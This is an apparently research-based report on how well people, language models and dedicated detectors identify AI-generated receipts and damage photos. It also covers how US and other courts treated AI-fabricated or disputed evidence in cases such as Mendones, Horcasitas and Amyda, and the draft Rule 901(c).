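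Participants were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure". On fakes from the three strongest generators, they were right about half the time. They could still distinguish these fakes from real photographs slightly. Someone with no ability to do so would answer "synthetic" equally often for both, but participants gave that answer for 35.8% of real photographs and 48.5% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image fakes.

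The language models never rejected a real photograph, but they missed most of the fakes from the four strongest generators. With real and fake images weighted equally, they scored between 66% and 79%, all above the human figure. Their overall accuracy was lower than the human result, at 41.9% to 63.8%, because the two groups saw different mixes of images. Half of the images each person saw were real, compared with one in seven for the models, so a tendency to answer "real" lowered the models' accuracy far more.

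A model from the same company as the generator had no great advantage. Gemini 3 Pro detected only 7% of the fakes made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tuoi Tre News' *AI's blind spot* (2025) reports a similar failure outside the laboratory. People in the Philippines asked a chatbot about a viral photograph of a lawmaker, and it did not identify the picture as fake, although it had generated the picture itself.

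### How confidence relates to accuracy

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It matters to a claims handler deciding how much to trust someone who is certain that a piece of evidence is real. Participants were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2, and 82% when they rated it at 7. Tan and colleagues calculated an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.20 for people and 0.32 to 0.54 for the models, where 0 is perfect calibration. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence 5 but only 29% at confidence 7.

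This reversal is partly due to the mix of images. GPT-5.1 was right only about 20% of the time when it answered "real", because fakes far outnumbered real photographs. With equal numbers of each, the same behaviour would have made those answers right about 60% of the time. The mix does not explain why so few of the models' answers indicated doubt. Depending on the model, 87% to 100% of answers came with a confidence of 6 or 7, and three of the four models never answered "unsure".

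The models' confidence ratings added information to their verdicts. The researchers combined each verdict and confidence rating into a score for how synthetic the image looked. Gemini 3 Flash scored a fake higher than a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. An insurer could therefore catch more fakes by treating a less confident "real" as a warning, but it would probably start rejecting some real photographs too.

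Participants' slower judgements were less accurate. The fastest fifth of judgements took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. Harder images probably took longer, so this does not mean that hurrying improves accuracy. Participants were no more accurate at the end of a session than at the beginning, but nobody told them which answers had been right.

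### Combining people and models

People and models tended to fail on different images. Tan and colleagues measured how closely two judges' results matched, using a correlation where 0 means their results were unrelated and 1 means they succeeded and failed on exactly the same images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models, so a second model adds little to the first. All four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent.

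The figure for people is less reliable because participants gave only 1,308 definite answers about the 1,200 fakes, so the result for each fake usually came from one or two people. One person's guess is a noisy measure of how hard an image is for people in general, and noise lowers a correlation.

There is other evidence that people and models use different clues. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. One participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models classified it as real with a confidence of 6 or 7. When GPT-5.1 judged an image real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible flaws, compared with 14% of people's explanations.

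On 18.8% of images, most people were right and most models were wrong. These were all fakes, since the models made no mistakes on real photographs. This is hard to use in practice, because people also called more than a third of the real photographs fake. When a person calls an image fake and a model calls it real, a manager cannot tell whether the person has caught a fake or misjudged a real photograph. On another 15.2% of images, both the people and the models were wrong.

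### Experienced reviewers without a warning

The participants in SLED-1400 were lay people who knew that some images might be AI-generated, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. They could not zoom in, and they had to judge each image by its appearance alone, without a claim history, witness or second photograph. 98% of the written reasons were in Chinese, so the results may not hold for people in other countries. The generators and language models date from 2025 or very early 2026, and newer generators may be harder to detect.

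In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with experience reviewing loan documents. They gave each person a full set of papers for one applicant and did not mention forgery. AI agents had created 134 forgeries for three invented applicants by replacing the name, address and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar files.

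The reviewers identified a real sign of forgery in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 involved account or taxpayer numbers that didn't match, and none involved a visible flaw. Reviewers complained about the look of some savings statements, but the genuine ones had the same shaded bands and layout.

Three reviewers are too few to represent a profession, and the researchers included no genuine applications, so they could not measure how often reviewers would wrongly reject one. The researchers also knowingly left the mismatched numbers in some files. In the 31 judgements of files without a mismatch, no reviewer identified a real sign of forgery. Ren and some of the other researchers are connected with the anti-fraud company Scam.ai. Even so, the result supports the earlier advice to compare records, because the reviewers' experience did not appear to help them judge files by appearance.

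People are also poor at detecting edited pictures. According to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*, researchers used GPT-Image-2 to change totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time.

### Real receipts that looked fake

Receipts had the highest rate of false rejection in SLED-1400. Participants rejected 51.3% of real receipts and missed 29.1% of fake ones. For damaged electronics, missed fakes were the more common error, with participants missing 43.1% of fakes and rejecting 31.2% of real photographs.

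People who wrongly rejected a receipt often pointed to creases, warped paper or uneven text, which are all normal on thermal paper that has been in someone's pocket. Advice to look closely for flaws may therefore cause more of these errors, since these participants were already finding flaws and misinterpreting them.

Suppose people with these error rates check 1,000 receipts, of which 20 are fake. They flag about 14 of the fakes (70.9% of 20) and about 503 of the 980 genuine receipts (51.3% of 980). Only about 2.7% of the 517 flagged receipts are fake, compared with 2% of all the receipts. The company would have to question more than half of the employees' claims and would still pay about six false ones.

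A real approver would probably flag fewer receipts than this. Participants saw equal numbers of real and fake images, which may have encouraged them to answer "synthetic" often. The 51.3% also comes from 119 judgements of only 20 real receipts, so a few odd-looking ones could have raised it considerably. Participants may also have found some layouts suspicious if many receipts came from countries whose receipts they did not know.

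### No false alarms in 200 photographs

The language models seem to avoid this problem, since they rejected none of the real photographs. Gemini 3 Flash classified 90% of the receipt images correctly. It accepted all 20 real receipts, so it must have caught about 106 of the 120 fakes, or 88%. At that rate it would find about 18 of the 20 fakes in the example. The reliability of its flags would depend on how close its false rejection rate is to zero.

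A sample of 200 photographs is too small to settle that. A model that wrongly rejected 1.5% of real photographs would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on a random sample of 200, so the usual conclusion from a perfect score is that the true rate is probably below 1.5%. At that rate, there would be about 15 false flags among 980 genuine receipts, nearly as many as the 18 correct flags.

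The evidence about receipts is weaker still, because only 20 of the photographs showed receipts. A model that wrongly rejected 14% of genuine receipts would have about a 5% chance of accepting all 20. In the example, it would flag about 137 genuine receipts, so only about one flag in nine would be right. The test is therefore compatible with a false-rejection rate anywhere from zero to about 14%. Testing four models does not produce four times as much evidence, because they judged the same photographs and tended to make the same errors.

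Larger tests show that false rejection rates vary widely between models. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 300 real receipts and 935 generated ones. The models wrongly rejected between 1.7% and 90.3% of the real receipts. In the TextRich benchmark, which tests detection of GPT-Image-2 images, Wang and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3.5-27B rejected 36 of 986 real receipts and caught 85% of the fakes. The table applies the error rates from all three studies to the same 1,000 receipts.

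| Judge | Error rates from | Fakes flagged, of 20 | Genuine receipts flagged, of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | Tan and colleagues | 14 | 503 | 3% |
| Crowd workers | Zhang and colleagues | 15 | 118 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues | 19 | 69 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 16 | 23 | 41% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Zhang and colleagues | 11 | 56 | 16% |
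| Grok 4 | Zhang and colleagues | 20 | 885 | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 17 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Wang and colleagues | 17 | 36 | 32% |

At least half of each judge's flags would be wrong. The table can't be used to rank the judges, because the studies used different real receipts and different generators. The crowd workers in GPT4o-Receipt rated each receipt's realism from 1 to 5 rather than saying whether it was fake, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as a rejection. Counting a score of 4 as a rejection too would have raised the share of real receipts rejected from 12% to 31%.

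The strongest models in that study benefited because the prices on the older fakes often did not add up. A subtotal might read $24.99 when the items came to $24.74. Claude Sonnet reported that the sums were wrong in 97% of the generated receipts, though this figure relies on the models' own assessments. The crowd workers judged only visual appearance and spent about 14 seconds on a typical receipt, so they had little chance of noticing these errors. The researchers expect this clue to become less useful as generators improve.

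The generated receipts were also PNG files, while the real ones were JPEGs. Traces of JPEG compression could have helped a model tell them apart for reasons unrelated to forgery.

### Specialised detectors and dense text

The three purpose-built detectors that Tan and colleagues tested did much worse than a general language model. UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 fakes, CNNDetect caught 1.2%, and a third detector caught 9.2%. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the real photographs. UnivFD and CNNDetect date from 2023 and 2020, so their results show mainly that old detectors do not recognise the output of new generators. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy for its own newer detector on a set of GPT-Image-2 images.

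Detectors have more trouble with images that contain a lot of text, such as receipts, screenshots and official notices. In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 specialised detectors and three language models on 20,000 such images in 28 languages, half of them real. No method reached 80% accuracy. The best detector, GAPL, scored 79.3%. It caught 76% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17.5% of the real images as fake. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the real images but caught only 38% of the fakes.

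The researchers tested whether text made fakes harder to detect by comparing images from one generator, GPT-Image-2, with and without visible text. A detector called FreqNet caught 90% of generated scenes without visible text but only 27% of text-heavy fakes. The detection rate fell from 93% to 38% for GPT-5.4 and from 96% to 76% for GAPL.

*Beyond Natural Images*, the September 2026 paper that introduced the AIGDoc collection, contains a more tightly controlled comparison. The researchers made fake versions of 545 photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, using the same generators and settings for both. They set each of six detectors to wrongly flag 5% of real images as fake. One of the best, DDA, caught 73% of the fake scenes but only 59% of the fake documents. Averaged over the six detectors, the AUC was about seven points lower for documents.

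Detectors trained on natural photographs learn to recognize the faint patterns that generators leave in fine detail, which also appear in generated videos. They can pick up these traces in a picture of a wall or the sky because it contains little other sharp detail. In a page of text, the edges where dark letters meet pale paper produce strong fine detail whether the document is real or fake, and these detectors have not learned to separate it from a generator's traces. In TextFake, the accuracy of one such detector, Gram-Net, fell from 89% on images with the least text to 45% on images with a moderate amount.

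The AIGDoc paper argues that traces of AI generation are still there but that detectors apply the wrong cut-off. A detector gives each image a score and usually calls it fake if the score is above 0.5. In tests on small regions of documents, dense text lowered the scores. To wrongly reject only 5% of genuine regions, a detector called B-Free needed a cut-off of 0.78 for regions without text and 0.21 for those with the most text. With these adjusted cut-offs, B-Free caught 59% of fakes from the densest regions and 43% from regions without text, an advantage for dense text that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 hides.

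Many detectors also examine only the centre of an image, which in a document may be mostly blank paper. The researchers trained their own detector, and directing it to the area with the most text raised its average accuracy on AIGDoc from 69.5% to 79.1%. Training it on documents raised this to 85.3%. The best existing detector scored 70.2%.

A wrong cut-off probably does not account for all the failures in TextFake, because many detectors also did poorly on average precision, a measure that does not depend on a cut-off. The type of image may matter, since about 80% of TextFake's images are screenshots, while the AIGDoc test of text density used photographs of paper. Even the detector trained on documents was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when Nano Banana 2 had edited a digital document.

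Tools for finding altered text in documents can also miss AI edits. Many look for sharp boundaries around a pasted word or number, but an AI edit can blend the change into its surroundings. According to *GPT4o-Receipt*, *AIForge-Doc* (2026) found that two such tools became much less accurate on financial documents that AI had edited.

### Detection after compression

Compression makes generated images harder to detect, as it does with generated videos. The strongest detector in TextRich, NPR, was 89% accurate overall on the original files, although it missed nearly all the fake tables. After JPEG compression, it caught almost none of the fakes in any category. The generated images were PNG files and some of the real ones were JPEGs, so NPR's original score may have depended partly on file format.

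*TextFake* reports that a detector called DFFreq accepted every image, real or fake, after compression. When the researchers added random visual noise, it rejected nearly everything, including 98.8% of the real images. An expense system that relied on such a detector could approve every fake receipt or reject almost every genuine one, depending on how the images had reached it.

Accuracy also varied unexpectedly by language. Three specialised detectors averaged 87% for Burmese but only 58% for English, which ranked 26th of the 28 languages. The researchers suggest that generators reproduce English more convincingly because they have had more English text to learn from. A company's test of a detector in one language may therefore not predict its accuracy in another.

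### What the generators agreed to make

All six generators in the SLED-1400 collection produced an image for each of the researchers' 200 descriptions. The descriptions asked for realistic photographs in the style of documentary evidence, with subjects including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts.

Every request eventually succeeded, but the generators may have refused some of them at first. When an attempt failed, for example because of a system error or an incomplete output, the researchers sent the same description again until they obtained a valid image. They do not report the number of attempts or count refusals separately, so a generator that refused nine times before producing a picture would look the same in the final collection as one that complied immediately. The descriptions covered what should appear in the picture, so we also cannot tell from the results how the generators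 would have treated someone who mentioned a false refund claim.

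## AI-made exhibits in court: Mendones and Horcasitas

Besides examining an image she doubts, a judge can order the person who filed it to explain under oath where it came from, and can punish that person for lying. In 2025 a California judge did both in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after two plaintiffs filed AI-generated video testimony as if it were real. A year later, in *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona appeals court threw out a prison sentence because of a video that everyone in the courtroom knew was AI-made.

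### The exhibits in Mendones

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued Cushman & Wakefield and others without a lawyer in Alameda County Superior Court over a housing dispute. Frank on Fraud's *Deepfake Fraud Testimony Caught In Court By Judge* describes the suit as an $8.7 million claim against their property management company. In March 2025 the plaintiffs asked for summary judgment, in which a court decides a case without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Courts usually decide such requests on written evidence and recordings, so a filmed witness may never have to answer questions in person.

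Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of the exhibits were altered or AI-generated. The table draws on the passages of her order quoted by eDiscovery Today in *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) and by Michael Berman, who covered the case for EDRM, an organisation concerned with electronic evidence.

| Exhibits | What the plaintiffs offered | What looked wrong | The judge's finding |
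|---|---|---|---|
| 6A and 6C | Video testimony from a witness, Geri Haas | Monotone speech, little facial expression, lips out of step with the words, a looping picture | AI-generated |
| 7 | Photographs from a Ring doorbell camera | A man in colour against a black-and-white background | Materially altered |
| 35 and 40 | Screenshots of group chats, said to be from Instagram and Zoom | The same menu bar in both, odd lettering in exhibit 40 | AI-generated or materially altered |
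| 3, 6B, 21 and 27 | Other evidence, including another video | Judge remained suspicious | None |

Kolakowski suspected nine exhibits but made findings about only five, so Frank on Fraud goes too far when it says the plaintiffs submitted nine pieces of fake evidence. She firmly attributed only the two Haas videos to AI. Anyone with an ordinary photo editor could have pasted the man into the doorbell picture.

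The judge could compare the Haas videos with exhibit 36, which appeared to be a genuine recording of the same witness. She wrote that the women in 6A and 6C bore "a passing resemblance" to Haas but were not her. Their accent, rhythm, gestures and word choice were different.

At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. This made the judge more suspicious, and on 11 July she ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Mendones then declared that AI had played a part in videos 6A to 6D, and blamed Haas for giving her the testimonial. The main questions about those videos were then who had used AI and whether the plaintiffs had known.

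### The argument about the iPhone

Judge Kolakowski found the plaintiff's explanation of why Haas looked robotic "unbelievable", partly because of the metadata in exhibit 6A. If the metadata was accurate, the video came from the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, arrived with iOS 18 and requires at least an iPhone 15 Pro.

This would be a good answer to a claim that the phone's built-in AI had distorted a real recording. It does not show who made the video, because Haas, the plaintiffs or somebody else could have used a website or a computer instead of Apple Intelligence. If the file did come straight from the camera of a phone sold in 2014, that would be a reason to think the recording was genuine.

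The judge had other reasons to distrust the metadata. It contained entries that video files do not usually have, including a copyright claim, and she suspected that someone with editing access had added material later. Her argument about the phone was consistent with this suspicion because it began "assuming the veracity of the metadata". But if the metadata was false, the phone model named in it is not evidence of how the video was made. The plaintiffs would still have submitted a doctored file, though someone else could have doctored it before they received it.

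Berman compares this part of the order with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a 2021 federal case. The plaintiff produced an image of a harassing text message that she said had appeared on her iPhone 5, and a defence expert proved that the phone's operating system could not have displayed one of the emojis. That disproved the exhibit itself, whereas the limits of the phone in *Mendones* ruled out at most one explanation for a strange-looking video.

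### What would work against a better fake

A more skilful forgery would lack most of the visible clues. Newer video generators are less likely to produce a looping picture or badly matched speech, and a close copy of Haas's voice and manner would weaken the comparison with exhibit 36. A genuine recording can also help the forger, and according to JD Supra's *Objection SustAIned*, the plaintiffs made the fake from an authentic video of the witness. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge quoted in Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, called the *Mendones* fakes crude and said the technology was already good enough that many judges would struggle to spot a fake.

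These clues could also lead a court to reject real testimony. A nervous witness who reads from notes may speak in a monotone and pause in odd places, and a poor video connection can put the sound out of sync with the lips. Kolakowski's comparison with a real recording reduced this risk, but many courts will have no such recording.

Her other evidence depended less on picture quality. The plaintiffs said two screenshots came from different messaging services, but both had the same menu bar. A sharper image would not have resolved that contradiction, though a more careful forger might have avoided it. The missing witnesses were a reason to ask questions but did not prove forgery, since an honest litigant may have a genuine recording of somebody who later died. When the witness is alive, the most direct check is to question her, which is possible however convincing the fake is.

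### Why the judge dismissed the case

On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski imposed a terminating sanction, which ends a case as a penalty for misconduct. She struck out the complaint and dismissed the action with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not bring the same claims again. DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* (2025) explains that she relied on section 128.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure. Under that section, people who file court papers certify that their factual claims are supported by evidence.

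She considered three other responses. She thought a fine was too mild because fabricated testimony does more damage than the invented case citations for which courts had fined people before. She found referring the plaintiffs for criminal prosecution "too severe and not sufficiently remedial". A referral might have led to charges such as perjury or forgery, but it would not have repaired the harm to the civil case.

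The third possibility was to exclude the fake exhibits and let the case continue. Kolakowski called this "effectively toothless" because other fakes might get past the court or the defendants. She had already written that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse the remaining suspect exhibits. Dismissal avoided the need to sort the exhibits, but it also ended any valid part of the plaintiffs' claim, which would be a serious loss for plaintiffs whose exhibits a court wrongly found to be fake.

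The plaintiffs had contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September. They later asked her to reconsider. According to Futurism's *Burden of Spoof*, they argued that she had failed to prove that AI made the video, and the court denied their request on 6 November. Their argument was hard to reconcile with Maridol Mendones's sworn statement that AI had played a part. It also did not address the stated ground for the sanction, which was that they had intentionally submitted false evidence, because a video of an actor pretending to be Haas would have been false too.

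As a trial court's order, the decision does not bind other courts.

### An AI video that nobody hid

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A jury convicted him of manslaughter. Several of Pelkey's relatives and friends spoke at the sentencing on 1 May 2025. His sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey addressed the court.

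Wales wrote the figure's words herself, and PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes her as saying, "Our goal was to make the judge cry." Her script, as quoted in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025), introduced the figure as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". She also wrote lines forgiving Horcasitas and saying that in another life he and Pelkey could have been friends.

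Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He said the statement felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that 10.5 years was the longest term available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

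Horcasitas appealed. His lawyer had not objected to the video at the sentencing, so the Arizona Court of Appeals could intervene only for fundamental error, a mistake serious enough to make the proceeding unfair. On 30 September 2026, a three-judge panel found one. It upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and sent the case back for resentencing.

### Why the disclosure was not enough

The state and Pelkey's family argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister and no different from other videos shown at sentencings, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state added that Wales had been close to her brother, that the script reflected what she believed he would have said, and that it was consistent with a statement he had written, which another brother read in court.

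Unlike the written statement the brother read aloud, which was in Pelkey's own words, the video used an imitation of Pelkey's voice to speak someone else's words. The judge knew from the opening disclosure that AI had produced the picture and sound, but the disclosure gave him no evidence that Pelkey would have forgiven the man who killed him.

The panel wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and the victim's own views. A sister who says "I think he would forgive you" is clearly giving her opinion. The figure in the video said "I believe in forgiveness" as if Pelkey were speaking, and called the video "a true representation" of who he was. The panel cited that claim and concluded, "No disclaimer could cure that error." *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes this as a problem of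 attribution, separate from whether the family disclosed the use of AI.

The panel did not object to emotion in general. It compared the video with photographs from an earlier Arizona murder case, *State v. Rose*, showing a police officer's children standing at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being too prejudicial, but they recorded a real moment. For the same reason, the panel did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the AI video.

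The weakest part of the decision is its account of how the video affected the sentence. A message of forgiveness might be expected to help the defendant, and Lang said that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence". According to PetaPixel, he also told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from the heart "as you saw it", so he seems to have understood at some level that the words were theirs. But the video may have made Pelkey's death feel like a greater loss. The panel acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video influenced Lang but wrote that "there is no question it played a role".

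The conviction survived because the family made the video after the jury had reached its verdict. "Juries never saw this," Wales told 404 Media. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that Lang will also conduct the new sentencing. Wales, who wrote the video's script, is prepared to read it aloud there herself.

### Other fabricated exhibits

Courts dealt with forged evidence long before AI generators, and a large recent case did not depend on AI. In February 2026 a federal court in California sanctioned the City of Los Angeles in *Garcia*, a lawsuit about its clearance of homeless people's belongings. The *Order Granting Sanctions* (2026) describes a forensic examination of records from 144 cleanups. According to the plaintiffs' report on it, more than 90% of the cleanups were affected by destroyed or altered evidence or other abuses. Most involved documents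 modified or fabricated after the city knew it had to preserve them.

The examination in *Garcia* detailed individual changes to the city's reports. Kolakowski had no comparable help with the exhibits in *Mendones*. A convincing final version protects a forger less when an examiner can study the document's history, whether the forger made the changes with an AI model or a word processor.

Invented case citations are a separate problem from fake exhibits, although news coverage often discusses them together. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a brief may cite court decisions that do not exist. The other side can look up each decision in a legal database, but there is no equivalent database of everything a witness has said. The filer's intent may also differ. News From The States reports that the Arizona Court of Appeals considers invented citations unjustifiable whether "intentional or unintentional",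 because lawyers and litigants have a duty to check them. In *Mendones*, the judge found that the plaintiffs had filed false evidence on purpose. Counting the two kinds of case together would make fabricated evidence seem much more common than the known rulings establish.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Futurism describes *Mendones* as one of the first documented cases of its kind, "or at least one that was caught". A fake becomes a known case only if somebody notices it, a judge rules on it and the ruling reaches the public. Crude fakes are the most likely to meet all three conditions. A convincing one may never arouse suspicion, and if an opponent settles because of it, no judge will rule on it. Small-claims courts and tribunals often publish no reasons, so an altered receipt in a dispute over a deposit would probably leave no public record.

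The National Center for State Courts warns in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that courts cannot rely on detection software to find other fakes. The plaintiffs in *Mendones* represented themselves, but this doesn't show that self-represented litigants forge evidence more often than other people. They may have fewer resources to make a convincing fake, and they have no lawyer to question an exhibit before they file it.

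Known cases also give little information about real evidence mistaken for fake. If a judge decides that a real video is a deepfake and the decision stands, anyone compiling a list of court cases will count it as a fake that the court caught.

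## Real footage called fake: State v. Amyda and the rules on authenticity

A court that wrongly rejects a real recording may let an attacker go free or leave an injured person without a case. In *State v. Amyda*, decided on 9 October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court considered how much a defendant must show before a judge excludes a video as a possible deepfake. It applied a test for disputed exhibits that is much older than AI-generated video.

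### The ordinary test

Under Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an exhibit (the proponent) must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable finding that it is what the proponent claims. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the exhibit genuine, even if she doubts it herself. If so, the jury sees the exhibit and decides for itself. In the federal appeals decision *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, Grasz (2026) calls this standard a "low bar". Iowa's rule is similar.

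A proponent can meet this standard in several ways. Someone who saw the event can testify that the video shows it accurately, or someone who knows a speaker's voice can identify it. A technician can explain the system that made the recording and show that it produces accurate results. The proponent can also rely on the recording's content and circumstances, such as a recognisable room or a timestamp that fits other evidence.

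Security cameras run unattended, so often no one witnessed what they recorded. Courts can then admit the footage under the "silent witness" doctrine if the party offering it shows that the recording is reliable. A shop manager, for example, might explain how the cameras work, how the system stores its files and how she exported the clip.

Proof of authenticity can be indirect. In an earlier Iowa case, *State v. Manning*, the jury saw a police body-camera recording of a shop's surveillance video. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the prosecution explained that the shop had given a detective the wrong timestamps, and he noticed too late to obtain the right footage. Tabor (2025), writing for the Iowa Court of Appeals, ordered a new trial because nobody had properly authenticated the recording. The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously restored the conviction.

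*Belt* concerned a man who died in South Dakota in 2023 after attackers beat him and ran him over. A neighbour's home camera recorded part of the assault, but the neighbour died before the trial. An FBI agent downloaded the clips from her phone without learning the name of the app or the make of the camera. Some gaps between clips lasted more than 20 minutes, and no clip showed the car hitting the victim.

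Two of the three appeal judges accepted the footage because it matched other evidence. Witnesses recognised voices, and the clips showed a dark car, a fire and a police officer's arrival at the expected times. The defence suggested that the neighbour had deleted parts to protect her niece. The majority thought this improbable, since there were also gaps at times when nothing was happening. The dissenting judge objected that nobody had explained how the camera worked or whether a user could delete clips. The matching details are good evidence that the clips were real, but they give little indication of whether any were missing.

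The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear *United States of America v. Bailey Belt* in July 2026. Nobody in the case had blamed AI, but one judge wrote, in a dissent published with the order, that rapid advances in generated video were a reason for courts to "be more stringent in considering foundation".

### What the court decided in Amyda

*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the Iowa case. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history.

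The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the abuse or could explain how the recording was made. The woman could do neither, because she had been asleep. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, under which Iowa courts generally accept a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. His lawyer said that well-known deepfakes raised such a question.

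The trial court admitted the video, the jury convicted Amyda, and both appeal courts upheld the conviction. The Iowa Supreme Court held that the woman's detailed identification was enough to authenticate the video. It acknowledged the growing risk of convincing fakes, but Amyda had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. If the existence of deepfake technology were enough to raise a genuine question about authenticity, defendants could raise one about every recording.

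The ruling disadvantages someone falsely accused with a good fake. A person who had photographs of the bedroom and the tattooed hand could use them to make a video that passed the woman's test. The defendant would then need evidence that the particular file was fake, which is hard to find when the original device is missing. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner quoted in a memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, considers examining the source device the only consistently reliable method. A phone's records can show which app created a file and when. Because the device was missing in this case, neither side could check it.

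### A stricter ruling in New York

Eight months before *Amyda*, New York's highest court voted four to three to exclude recordings in *Matter of M.S.* The recordings came from a hacked security camera, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*. A family court had relied largely on them to find that a mother had failed to protect her daughter from abuse.

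The furniture in the recordings matched the real room. The majority said that the spread of deepfakes had made such matches "a more suspect form of authentication", because forgers often start with pictures of real places. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*, the judges were also troubled by the bizarre way the clips had come to light and the long delay before anyone recovered them. One man who had kept the clips was also good with technology.

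Judge Singas, dissenting, called the deepfake defence "patently baseless" and said the majority was demanding expert testimony to rebut it. Judge Troutman asked how a party could disprove an unfounded accusation if matching details no longer counted.

The two cases had similar facts but different results. Both recordings had an uncertain history, and both showed a room that matched a real one. The Iowa court expected the challenger to produce evidence against the video, while the New York majority found the recordings' history doubtful enough that the party offering them had to address it.

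### Claims about police cameras

Body-camera footage usually has a clearer history, since the police can say who handled it. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), the Ontario Court of Justice accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the court still rejected claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated, because nothing supported them.

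A federal court in Nevada considered more detailed accusations in *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026). A man suing over a scuffle with casino security said that someone had altered police and casino recordings to insert words he never spoke. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage. A police systems administrator replied that the force could not add material to its recordings, and a forensic analyst vouched for the casino's files. The judge also watched the footage and found no alteration. Both statements came from the side accused of tampering, but the man had no evidence to rebut them.

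### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

*Amyda* and *Medow* leave open what should happen when a challenger does have evidence of a fake. Under the ordinary test, the proponent still needs only enough evidence for a reasonable finding that the item is authentic. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia, one side claimed that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the speaker's voice had identified it, although a good voice clone could fool the same witness.

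The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for this situation. The text appears in Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, and has two steps:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated all or part of the exhibit.
2. If the challenger does so, the proponent must show the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

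If the challenger fails at the first step, the ordinary test applies. If the evidence at the second step is evenly balanced, the judge excludes the exhibit. If the judge admits it, the challenger can still argue to the jury that it is fake. The draft also requires reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excuses it.

Suppose a homeowner sues her neighbour for smashing her front window and offers a clip from her doorbell camera. She testifies that the camera hangs by her door, records when something moves, and sent the clip to her phone that night. Her testimony would probably be enough to pass the ordinary test for authenticity, but the neighbour replies that the clip is a deepfake.

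| What the neighbour offers | Likely result under draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|
| A news story about how easily AI makes doorbell clips | No inquiry, because the story has nothing to do with this clip |
| His sworn statement that he never went to her door | Uncertain |
| The camera company's log, which lists no recording that night | The judge may well require the homeowner to show that the clip is probably genuine |

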